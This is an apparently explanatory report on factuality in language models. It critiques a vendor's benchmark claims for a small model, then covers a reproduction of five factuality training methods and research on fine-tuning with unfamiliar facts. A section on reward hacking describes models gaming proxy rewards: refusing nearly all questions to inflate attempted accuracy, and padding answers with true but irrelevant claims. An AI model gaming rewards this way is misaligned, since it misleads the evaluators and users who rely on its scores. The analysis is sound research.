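In the headline comparison, only Humains-Junior had the scaffold. Anyone who can use the scaffold with Humains-Junior can also use it with GPT-4o, and by the paper's estimate it adds at most 5% to the length of a request. There is still a case for this design, since it compares Humains-Junior as its maker intends it to be used with GPT-4o as many people use it.

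Humains.com tested GPT-4o with the scaffold, and it scored 85.3% on the first 100 questions. The paper labels this result as not comparable with the main one, which used 500 questions. However, an appendix shows that Humains-Junior scored 75.3% on the same 100 questions with the same judges. On equal terms, GPT-4o therefore leads by 10 points, twice the margin.

The size of that lead is uncertain. Scaling the standard error from the main test to 100 questions gives about 4.5 points, so the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 19 points. Results from such small samples are unstable. In the paper's tests of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the scaffold appeared to raise the score by 10 points on 50 questions but lower it by 5 points on 100. GPT-4o also received three worked examples in its prompt, while Humains-Junior received one.

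GPT-4o was also weaker than the best model available in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.3% on the same 100 questions without the scaffold and 93.3% with it.

Humains.com says Humains-Junior costs about a nineteenth as much as GPT-4o, but this figure uses Microsoft's price for the unmodified base model. In March 2026, no hosting company listed on Hugging Face offered Humains-Junior, so users had to run it themselves. The paper estimates that running it on a rented graphics card costs $0.0020 per request when the card handles 8 to 16 requests at once, about a third of GPT-4o's $0.00625. Handling one request at a time costs at least $0.0226, more than GPT-4o. Even at a nineteenth of the price, Humains-Junior would save only about $6 per 1,000 answers, enough to pay someone earning $20 an hour for 18 minutes of checking.

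### Three judges, three results

The three judges disagreed about which model was better.

| Judge | GPT-4o | Humains-Junior | GPT-4o's lead | Only GPT-4o passed | Only Humains-Junior passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.8% | 75.2% | +12.6 | 97 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 77.6% | −8.6 | 57 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.8% | 65.4% | −1.6 | 98 | 106 |
| Average | 73.5% | 72.7% | +0.8 | | |

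The first two gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Humains.com interprets them as opposite biases that cancel out, and cites this as support for using several judges. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* combines judges for that reason. But the cancellation is reassuring only if we already know that the true difference is near zero. The verdicts would be the same if Claude were right, GPT-4o were wrong, and the average came out near zero because of which judges were chosen. Human grading could show which judge is closest to the truth.

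The confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of judges, because Humains.com calculated it by resampling the questions while keeping the same three judges. Treating those judges as a sample of possible judges would widen the 90% interval to roughly 18 points either side of the average.

The result no longer holds when one judge, GPT-4o, is removed. GPT-4o's average is then 75.8% and Humains-Junior's is 70.3%, a gap of 5.5 points, which exceeds the margin. GPT-4o is the obvious judge to remove because it was grading its own answers, although it rated Humains-Junior's higher.

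Humains.com planned to run this check by re-scoring the 500 questions with another judge in place of GPT-4o and reporting the result in the paper's appendix, but none of the appendices contains it. Assuming a similar standard error, the published figures imply that the new judge would have to score Humains-Junior about 6 points higher than GPT-4o for the models to pass again at the 5-point margin. That is possible, but one of the two remaining judges scores Humains-Junior only 1.6 points higher, and the other scores it lower.

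GPT-4o's baseline score also depends on the judges. In an early run with older judges, it scored 78% on the first 100 questions, close to its official leaderboard score at the time. With the newer judges, it scored 73.5% on all 500. Humains.com suggests that both the new judges and the different questions may have contributed to the drop. Results in its appendix suggest that the judges were the main cause, because the new panel gave GPT-4o 74.0% on the same first 100 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by a similar amount, from 82.6% to 78.7%. Changing the judges can therefore probably move a model's score by about 4 points, which is nearly as much as the margin.

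The second version of the official benchmark, FACTS Grounding, also uses new judge models with the same prompts, so Humains-Junior's 72.7% is not directly comparable with scores from the first version. As a rough check, though, the score is believable for a model of this size, since it is close to the 70.1% scored by the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

### From the score to failed answers

Humains-Junior's score of 72.7% is an average over three judges, so each judge failed about 273 of every 1,000 answers on average, though not necessarily the same ones. The judges agreed with one another on 74.6% of the answers. Together, the average score and the agreement rate limit how many answers all three judges could have failed, and how many at least one could have failed.

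| An answer fails if | Failures per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|
| all three judges reject it | 104 to 188 |
| GPT-4o rejects it (most lenient judge) | 224 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro rejects it (strictest judge) | 346 |
| at least one judge rejects it | 358 to 442 |

At least one answer in ten failed, even on the most generous count. One user asked when to test dogs for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection. Humains-Junior's answer included signs that the document listed for cattle, sheep and horses, and all three judges rejected it. A dog owner who hadn't read the document would have been unlikely to notice the mistake.

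Some failures are less serious than this. One judge rejected a GPT-4o answer about permanent residency in Spain even though, by Humains.com's own analysis, every fact in it was correct. The user had asked for routes without a significant time commitment, but the answer offered routes that take five years.

Answers can also pass without being very useful. A parent asked for the best co-sleeper, a cot that attaches to the bed. Without the scaffold, Humains-Junior recommended a specific product that the document did not name as the best, and failed. With the scaffold, it replied that the best choice depends on the parent's needs, listed some features and passed. That answer is faithful to the document, but some of the 17.7-point gain may come from less specific answers.

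In Humains.com's test, both models attempted more than 99% of the questions, but the benchmark defines an attempt loosely. It counts an answer as declined only if all three judges agree that the model did not try. The paper acknowledges that it did not analyse the length of answers, partial answers or calibration, so real coverage is unknown, as is whether the model's confidence could help to identify its errors. If a user could hold back the 15% of answers in which the model was least confident, and all of them were failures, the failure rate among the rest would fall from 27% to about 14%. If the model's confidence were uninformative, the rate would stay at 27%.

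### Errors over several steps

Many automated tasks need several correct answers in a row. If each of N steps succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance that all succeed is p to the power N. For five steps at Humains-Junior's score:

0.727 × 0.727 × 0.727 × 0.727 × 0.727 = 0.727⁵ ≈ 0.20

| Steps | Humains-Junior, no scaffold (55.0%) | Humains-Junior, scaffold (72.7%) | GPT-4o, scaffold, 100 questions (85.3%) |
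|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 53% | 73% |
| 3 | 17% | 38% | 62% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 4% | 20% |

Each of five steps would have to succeed 97.9% of the time for a 90% chance of completing them all. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that even at 99% per step, the chance of a fully correct run falls below half at 69 steps.

The 20% is only an illustration, because the steps in a real task are seldom independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the limits for two steps. If each step succeeds 72.7% of the time, the chance that both succeed can be anywhere from 45% to 73%, depending on how their errors are related. It is higher when the errors cluster, for example because one document is hard and the others are easy, and lower when the two steps tend to fail in different runs. An early mistake can also cause later ones. *Dependable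 Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which adding wrong earlier answers to a model's history made its later answers less accurate, even though the model had the knowledge and the plan it needed. Most of the other evidence for this effect is observational, so harder tasks may explain part of it. The effect doesn't make a flawless run less likely, because a flawless run contains no early mistake, but a run that has gone wrong tends to get worse.

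*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes splitting a task into the smallest possible steps, so that each one is easier and the system can correct errors before they spread. This is the best argument for using small models in long tasks. The method most naturally suits steps with short answers that a program can compare or check. The answers in FACTS Grounding, however, are long texts about long documents, and the three judges often disagreed on whether one was acceptable.

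### The case for autonomous use and the call for oversight

Humains.com presents the result as a step towards agents that work without supervision. It argues that small models are cheap enough to run continuously and that the scaffold makes them predictable enough for multi-step tasks. It also says its own systems have stayed factually accurate in long customer conversations since 2023 without human intervention.

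The claim of predictability rests mainly on a reported 25% reduction in variance. Humains.com obtained this figure by comparing scores as the sample grew from 10 to 500 questions, with standard deviations of 3.2 points without the scaffold and 2.4 with it. The scores printed in the appendix give the opposite result, about 3.0 without the scaffold and 3.7 with it. Either way, the figure mostly describes how the score settles as questions are added, not whether the model would give the same answer twice.

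The record in live use is more relevant, but it comes from supervised systems. Humains.com says in the paper's safety guidance that its systems use verified company documents, monitoring catches anomalies before customers see them, and human agents review high-stakes recommendations. The record therefore supports supervised use in a narrow field, not unchecked use, and the paper gives no error rate for it.

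The guidance is also much more cautious than the argument for autonomy. It lists human review of outputs among the safeguards even for verified documents, and it calls for "mandatory human oversight" in medical, legal and financial uses. In *Phi 3.5 mini instruct*, Microsoft advises evaluating the base model's accuracy before any specific use, particularly in high-risk scenarios.

One reason for the caution is that the scaffold requires the model to follow the document even when the document is wrong. If a leaflet misprints a dose, a faithful answer repeats the misprint, and FACTS Grounding would count it as correct. For dangerous subjects, Humains.com suggests adding an instruction to refuse when the document conflicts with established safety guidelines. This works only if the model learned the right dose in training, and small models are weakest at recalling facts without a source document.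 The headline score also comes from a prompt without the extra instruction.

### What outside evidence exists

No independent test of Humains-Junior has turned up. By June 2026, the paper's page on Hugging Face linked to the model but not to any datasets or demonstrations, and nobody had reported a result in the comments. The model card gives no FACTS Grounding score. It claims a 20% improvement on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and, without giving figures, "supreme performance" at avoiding hallucinations in internal tests. The card omits the paper's call for human oversight, but it does warn that the model specialises in customer care and may do less well elsewhere.

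Anyone willing to share contact details can download the model, and the scaffold and test questions are public. An outsider could repeat the comparison, giving both models the scaffold and using different judges. The licence allows this for non-commercial purposes, but a business has to buy a licence from Humains.com to use the model.

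## Testing whether a factuality gain can be reproduced

Other groups besides Humains.com have reported that training made a model more factual, and outsiders have tested some of their claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published training methods, in what they describe as the first independent reproduction of the five. They first followed each paper's set-up as closely as they could, then applied all five methods to the same 8-billion-parameter model and gave every version the same tests. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results, and in the shared tests no method gave a substantial gain over the original model.

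Four of the five methods were published with results for small models. The exception is FLAME, whose main results are for a model with 70 billion parameters.

### How the five methods train a model

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that a model hallucinates more after training on facts it doesn't already know. When an instruction called for facts, they therefore trained the model on its own answers instead of human-written ones. They then applied preference optimisation to pairs of its answers, favouring the one with the larger share of correct claims.

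*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels each answer good or bad according to whether its F1@100 (the F1@K score with K set to 100) passes a threshold. It also labels each sentence, counting it as good only if all its claims have support. Training makes the good answers and sentences more probable, and the method repeats the process three times with fresh answers.

**KnowRL.** Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, use reinforcement learning on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reward has three parts:

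R = r_format + r_answer + r_fact

- r_format is 1 if the output has the required layout and −1 if it doesn't.
- r_answer is 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.
- r_fact is the share of claims in the reasoning that a knowledge source supports, from 0 to 1.

**FactGRPO.** This is Amatya and colleagues' name for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which applies reinforcement learning to long answers. For an answer with T claims, S of them supported, the reward is:

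R = S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × w

Here w is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. Chen and colleagues' main version uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. An answer with the wrong layout scores −1.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers to each short training question. It uses how often the answers are right and how much they differ in meaning to describe whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it answers consistently. The description goes into the prompt, and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, with a bonus or penalty that depends on the description. A separate model then revises the answer using Wikipedia passages.

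### Published and reproduced gains

The table shows gains in percentage points, except for the FLAME preference rate, which is the share of comparisons that FLAME won against a model with standard training.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, FActScore on biographies | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, preference rate | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, F1@100, retrained 2-billion-parameter model | +24.8 | −2.6 |
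| FactAlign, F1@100, the developers' own 8-billion-parameter model | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| KnowRL, attempted accuracy on SimpleQA, the developers' own model | +2.6 | +3.7 |
| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FactGRPO, precision on general factual instructions | +19.5 | +2.8 |
| FAITH, precision on questions classed as known, reinforcement learning stage only | +1.2 | +0.3 |

The FactGRPO rows are the least informative about the method, even though they look the worst. Amatya and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, whereas Chen and colleagues trained the whole model on 40 high-end processors. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a much smaller gain before they measured it.

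When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce FLAME, it made biographies more factual, but by less than half the published amount, and the claim that it does not reduce helpfulness failed. Lin and colleagues had not released their code or reward models, so Amatya and colleagues used substitutes, which may explain part of the difference. But Chen and colleagues got a similar result training an 8-billion-parameter model with preference optimisation for factuality. Its precision rose by 22.8 points, but a judge model preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. This is fairly strong support, because that paper's lead author had also co-led the work on FLAME.

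The retrained FactAlign model got worse, but Amatya and colleagues had left out the general conversation data that Huang and Chen mix into training, and Huang and Chen had reported that the gain disappears without it. The model Huang and Chen released is a fairer test, and it did improve. Its F1@100 was 2.7 points above the base model's, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 4.2. Supported claims per answer rose from 30.5 to 32.4, while unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. The gain was slightly larger, 3.1 points, when Wikipedia replaced web search as the source of evidence. This improvement is the study's clearest evidence that factuality training can work.

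FactAlign's much larger published gain, on the 2-billion-parameter model, is less reassuring. F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5, but precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Most of the gain came from longer answers, which grew from 67 claims to 135. By a rough calculation, unsupported claims per answer rose from about 15 to about 28.

The settings file in KnowRL's published code has a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) ten times the one in the paper. Every model trained at that rate ended up refusing nearly all questions, as did models trained without the initial supervised stage. A model trained with the paper's settings and the supervised stage refused about 0.2% of its training questions.

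Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five research teams about such discrepancies. Only Dong and colleagues had replied when the study came out. They supplied the training data for FAITH's revision stage, but too late for the experiments, and confirmed that they had lost that stage's configuration for the 8-billion-parameter model. The reproduction therefore covers FAITH without the revision stage.

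### One model, the same tests

For the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. They used 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The wrong-answer column is calculated from the published figures.

| Training | SimpleQA: correct | Declined | Wrong | Attempted accuracy | TruthfulQA: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
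| None (original model) | 3.4% | 81.2% | 15.4% | 18.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 11.7% | 21.5% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 15.5% | 17.1% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 53.4% | 8.9% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 4.9% | 17.0% |

FLAME raised attempted accuracy from 18.1% to 21.5% by declining more questions, while the number of correct answers barely changed (32, compared with 34 without FLAME). This has some value for unchecked use, since 117 wrong answers would reach users instead of 154. But the models attempted so few questions that the 3.4-point difference could easily be chance, and nearly four out of five answers from the FLAME model were still wrong.

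FactGRPO has the highest accuracy on SimpleQA but would be one of the worst choices for use without human checking. It answered 18 more questions correctly than the original model and 380 more incorrectly. The original model declined most questions it could not answer, but the training largely removed this behavior.

On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH. Both models had already dropped to about these levels after the supervised stage, before any reinforcement learning. The later stage had little effect for any method, changing accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three. It also made little difference whether a method generated new answers during training, as KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH do, or learned from a set collected beforehand. Amatya and colleagues think the supervised stage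 sets the length and layout of answers, which leaves the later stage little room to change what the tests measure.

The long-answer tests used biographies and general factual instructions, scored with VeriScore. Because VeriScore counts any supported claim, whether or not it answers the question, Amatya and colleagues also had a language model remove irrelevant claims and calculated the scores again. These are the biography results:

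| Training | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, irrelevant claims removed | F1@20, irrelevant claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6 |

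Two improvements in the table are statistically significant. One is in FAITH's precision after irrelevant claims are removed, and it comes from answers so short that they barely contain a claim. The other is FactGRPO's gain of 1.7 points in F1@20, which is no longer significant if K is 23 instead of 20. However, when Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia, FactGRPO's precision was significantly higher than the original model's. A small real improvement after a tenth of the intended training is therefore plausible.

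### Earning a reward without better facts

Reward hacking is when a model learns to score well on a reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Each of these methods rewards a proxy for factual accuracy, such as the share of supported claims, and a model can raise its score in several ways without learning more facts.

One is to refuse, if the metric leaves refusals out. KnowRL's reward makes refusing attractive. If an answer has probability p of being right, r_answer is worth this much on average:

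2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

Leaving r_fact aside, a right answer scores 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected score than refusing only if the probability of being right, p, is above 2/3. This is the penalised scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the threshold set at 2/3. Under it, a model that gets about 2% of SimpleQA questions right should refuse nearly all of them.

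The reward is therefore defensible, but the reported metric is misleading. Ren and colleagues report attempted accuracy. In their own test of a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 SimpleQA questions, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The remaining 1.7%, or 5 questions, were correct both before and after. Attempted accuracy still rose, from 2.1% to 2.8%, because the model attempted fewer questions. (Amatya and colleagues give the published gain as 1.9% to 4.6%, perhaps from another version of the paper.)

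The effect was more extreme when Amatya and colleagues ran the released KnowRL model on 500 questions. Refusals rose from 10% to 93% and correct answers fell from nine to two, yet accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. Wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, which is a benefit if the alternative is a model that guesses. But 33 of the 35 answers the model gave were wrong, so a user still can't rely on the answers it gives.

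Ren and colleagues' own tests suggest that rewarding refusals matters more than fact-checking. With r_format alone, 74.0% of answers were wrong. Adding r_fact raised this to 80.7%, while adding r_answer lowered it to 60.7%. When they kept all three parts but deducted a point for refusals, 78.7% were wrong. They found the same trade-off in a rival method, FactTune, which trains on answers with high FActScores. FactTune cut another model's wrong answers from 76% to 43%, but also cut its correct answers from seven in 300 to one.

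A model can also earn a reward by writing true sentences about something other than the question. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil and named some famous ones. It scored 0.93 for factual precision. With λ = 0 and no preference from the judge, an answer with 13 claims, all supported, earns 13/14, or 0.93. A serious attempt at the biography with 20 claims, half of them supported, earns 10/21, or 0.48. A plain admission of ignorance contains no claims and earns 0. The relevance term can add only 0.1, too little to change that order.

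Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. Every other method that gave long answers produced them at least as often, so this doesn't prove that training taught the model to write them. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the number of supported claims per biography by 1.4 for the original model and 1.1 for FactGRPO. The reward is clearly flawed, but this short training run shows little sign that the model exploited the flaw.

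Chen and colleagues provide better evidence from their full-length training. Rewarding precision alone raised it from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge model preferred the new answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail raised precision to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%. They found that the answers included general statements that were true but had little to do with the question, so they added the relevance term. This raised the preference rate to 54.4%, with precision at 68.1%. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses similar safeguards, with a penalty for excessive length and a reward from a model of human preferences.

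FAITH's reward can favor very short answers because it accepts any answer that the reference answer contains, so "Wout" would pass for "Wout Weghorst". But the model's short answers probably come mainly from the supervised stage, which trains it on short reference answers. After that stage, the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. Dong and colleagues designed FAITH around short questions, where a three-word answer is often enough, but they present it as a general method for factuality.

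The reproduced FAITH model also almost never refused, although the method had classed between 17% and 56% of the questions in its four test sets as unknown to the model. This is probably because nothing in the training teaches refusal. The supervised stage supplies the correct answer even for unknown questions, and the bonus depends on the question, so it doesn't favor one answer over another.

### How far the measurement itself moves

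Changing how the tests were scored often changed the results more than any training method did.

| Change in the measurement | Effect |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia instead of web search as evidence for biographies | Precision falls by about 20 points and the ranking changes |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o as judge on TruthfulQA | Up to a third of the labels change |
| K = 29 instead of K = 5 for biographies | The original model's F1@K falls from 44.2 to 33.1 |
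| Irrelevant claims removed | Precision of long answers falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on instructions |
| Answers without any claims left out | FAITH's precision on instructions rises from 10% to 78% |
| A newly generated version of FactAlign's test questions | Scores shift by about 19 points |

Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. Even on the same answers, two runs of VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time.

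Most of these changes shift all the models' results in the same direction, so a comparison within one set-up can still be valid. For example, the large TruthfulQA losses of FactGRPO and FAITH appeared with both judges. The actual error rate is much harder to establish.

To check how often VeriScore's automatic verdicts were right, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without knowing those verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled for web support, and where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. Most of its mistakes were rejections of claims that did have support. The researchers confirmed 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of its rejections.

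VeriScore's precision scores are therefore probably too low. If those rates held for every biography by the original model, about 62% of its claims would have support, compared with VeriScore's 43%. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and deliberately included equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims. The relevance filter was also too strict. The researchers confirmed 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the real drop in precision from irrelevant claims is smaller than the table shows.

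### What the study can't rule out

Amatya and colleagues tested the methods under less favorable conditions than the original papers did. They trained only adapters, mostly with smaller training budgets, and ran each method once, so they can't estimate how much the results vary between runs. They also used only one base model and four English test sets. A method that failed in this shared test might still work on another model or with longer training.

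Some of the adaptations also removed part of what a method depends on. FLAME's central idea is to train a model on its own answers, but in the shared test Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from answers by people and by the older Llama-2-70B. KnowRL checks the facts in a model's written reasoning, but on open-ended prompts the Llama model never produced the layout that the reward checks for. FAITH ran without its revision stage, though in Dong and colleagues' own results that stage adds only about half a point of precision on average for the 8-billion-parameter model.

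The study is therefore weak evidence that these methods can't improve factuality, but much better evidence that a published gain doesn't necessarily carry over to another model, even when experienced researchers follow the instructions. A company that applies one of these methods to its own small model is in much the same position as Amatya and colleagues, because it often relies on one training run, an adapter and a limited budget.

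Chen and colleagues used different models for training and for evaluation, which makes a gain less likely to reflect the quirks of one judge. They acknowledge that they had no human validation, because checking one long answer by hand costs about $4. They also acknowledge that training against one verification system may have biased the model towards it. Using different models can't catch true but irrelevant claims, which both versions of VeriScore count as correct, but the separate preference test can.

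### What a reported gain should state

Before relying on a reported gain, a user should be able to find:

- how many questions the model got right, got wrong and declined, before and after training;
- for long answers, how many claims each contains and how many of them address the question;
- the judge model, evidence source and value of K, the treatment of empty answers, and whether the gain survives a change in any of these;
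- the scores of the original model and of the supervised stage alone, from the same test;
- a confidence interval for the gain, and the number of training runs behind it;
- how often people agreed with the automatic verdicts on a sample;
- where to get the trained model and code, and whether the settings match those in the paper.

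## Finding out what fine-tuning changed besides the target score

In tests by Amatya and colleagues, FAITH slightly raised a model's accuracy on SimpleQA but also stopped it from declining questions, which the accuracy figure doesn't show. Fine-tuning for other purposes, such as teaching a model about a company's products, can have similar side effects, often because the training data contains new facts.

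### Training on facts the model does not know

Later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked one of Google's PaLM 2 models closed-book questions about simple facts, such as a country's capital, repeating each question with different worked examples in the prompt. They then sorted the questions into four groups, from "highly known" (always right) through "maybe known" and "weakly known" to "unknown" (never right).

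They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in a straight line:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned to answer. A model would score about 44% after fully learning a set of known facts and about 29% after fully learning a set of unknown facts.

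Because the unknown facts take longest to learn, stopping training early made them almost harmless. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other known facts. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% after one or two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. The two studies share an author, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

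The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Attention layers carry information between words, and feed-forward layers appear to hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
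| All parameters, with self-distillation | within 1.5 points of the first row | 91% |
| All parameters, known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |

The last row shows that fine-tuning did no damage when the data contained nothing new. In self-distillation, the trainer saves a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then continues training on all the facts with a penalty for moving the model's word probabilities away from the copy's. LoRA adapters gave much less protection. Final accuracy on known facts stayed between 78% and 84% at every adapter size Kaplan and colleagues tried.

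*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to several types of knowledge, and to reasoning tasks as well as direct questions.

### Lost facts and learned guessing

A model might lose facts during fine-tuning because new facts use up limited storage, because it learns to answer whether or not it knows, or because learning a new fact disturbs similar facts already stored. Kaplan and colleagues tested the first two explanations against the third.

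Researchers taught a model which countries a set of invented places belonged to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with realistic names and by at most 4 with codes. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts, the loss grew as the names became more realistic, from 2.1 points for codes to 3.8, 7.2 and then 10.3 for the most realistic names. If the model had lost accuracy because it ran out of storage, the damage should have been similar for names and codes.

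Their explanation is that a model represents similar names in similar ways. Training it to answer "Greece" for Bergadena also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how much the two representations overlap. The probability that the model forgets a stored fact rises with this ratio:

η × √(M × r² / d) / m

η is the learning rate, M the number of new facts, r² their average squared overlap with the stored fact, d the size of the representation, and m the margin by which the right answer led before training. The formula predicts which facts are most at risk, but not how many the model will lose. It implies that a list of new drug names is riskier than a list of part numbers, although the experiment covered only places and countries.

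Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right, so their results provide little evidence about whether training makes a model invent answers to questions it never could answer. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Stick to What You Know*. They trained three versions of Qwen 3 4B on the same prompts and varied only how many of the factual claims in the answers the model already knew. Each training set included 302 refusals. They tested the models by asking for biographies of 500 people.

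| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Claims with support, in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The 302 refusals had a strong effect only when the other answers contained only what the model knew. This is good evidence that training on unfamiliar facts leads a model to answer without a basis. Half-unknown data did almost as much harm as fully unknown data. The test covers one model, and the training answers in the first version were somewhat longer (16.5 claims on average, against 12.6 in the last).

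### Matching the training data to the model

The obvious remedy is to remove unfamiliar facts from the training data. Becker and colleagues compared four ways of doing this on 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. FLAME trains the model on its own answers. UNIT-cut deletes claims that the model gives a low probability. Evidence Rewrite keeps only the claims in the model's own answers that Wikipedia supports. Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and asks the model five questions about each claim, asking each question twice. It keeps a claim if answers to at least two questions confirm it and answers to at most two contradict it.

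According to the Recall Rewrite test, Qwen 3 4B could not reliably recall roughly a fifth of the factual claims in this ordinary training set. The table shows results for the 500 biographies, with the unsupported claims calculated from the published figures.

| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
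| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones. Nearly all the refusals were about people for whom the ordinary model had invented facts. UNIT-cut's result is arguably more impressive, because it removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. The study's other main measure, FActScore, rose from 34.1 to 76.4 with Recall Rewrite, but this version of the score counts every refusal as fully correct.

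On a second test, which covered 500 entities from many fields, the supported share rose from 76.6% to 84.2% with Recall Rewrite. OLMo 3 7B also improved, from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies and from 77.9% to 82.7% on the second test. Qwen's average on four tests of general ability fell by only 0.9 points. Part of that loss came from 30 needless refusals, mostly of requests for creative writing.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports larger gains from a similar idea. The study trained LoRA adapters for three 7-billion-parameter models on biographies, plot summaries or definitions of medical terms. It compared Wikipedia text with text the models had written, after one of two filters had removed doubtful claims. The external filter checked each claim against Wikipedia. The internal filter was a small classifier that predicted from the model's internal activity whether a claim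 was true. The figures are the percentage of claims with support.

| Subject and model | Before training | Wikipedia text | Own text, external filter | Own text, internal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Mistral | 29.6 | 54.9 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Biographies, Gemma | 25.5 | 36.2 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Plots, Mistral | 13.6 | 34.4 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
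| Plots, Gemma | 28.7 | 21.4 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Plots, Llama 2 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Medical terms, Mistral | 34.6 | 56.8 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical terms, Gemma | 43.6 | 44.1 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical terms, Llama 2 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

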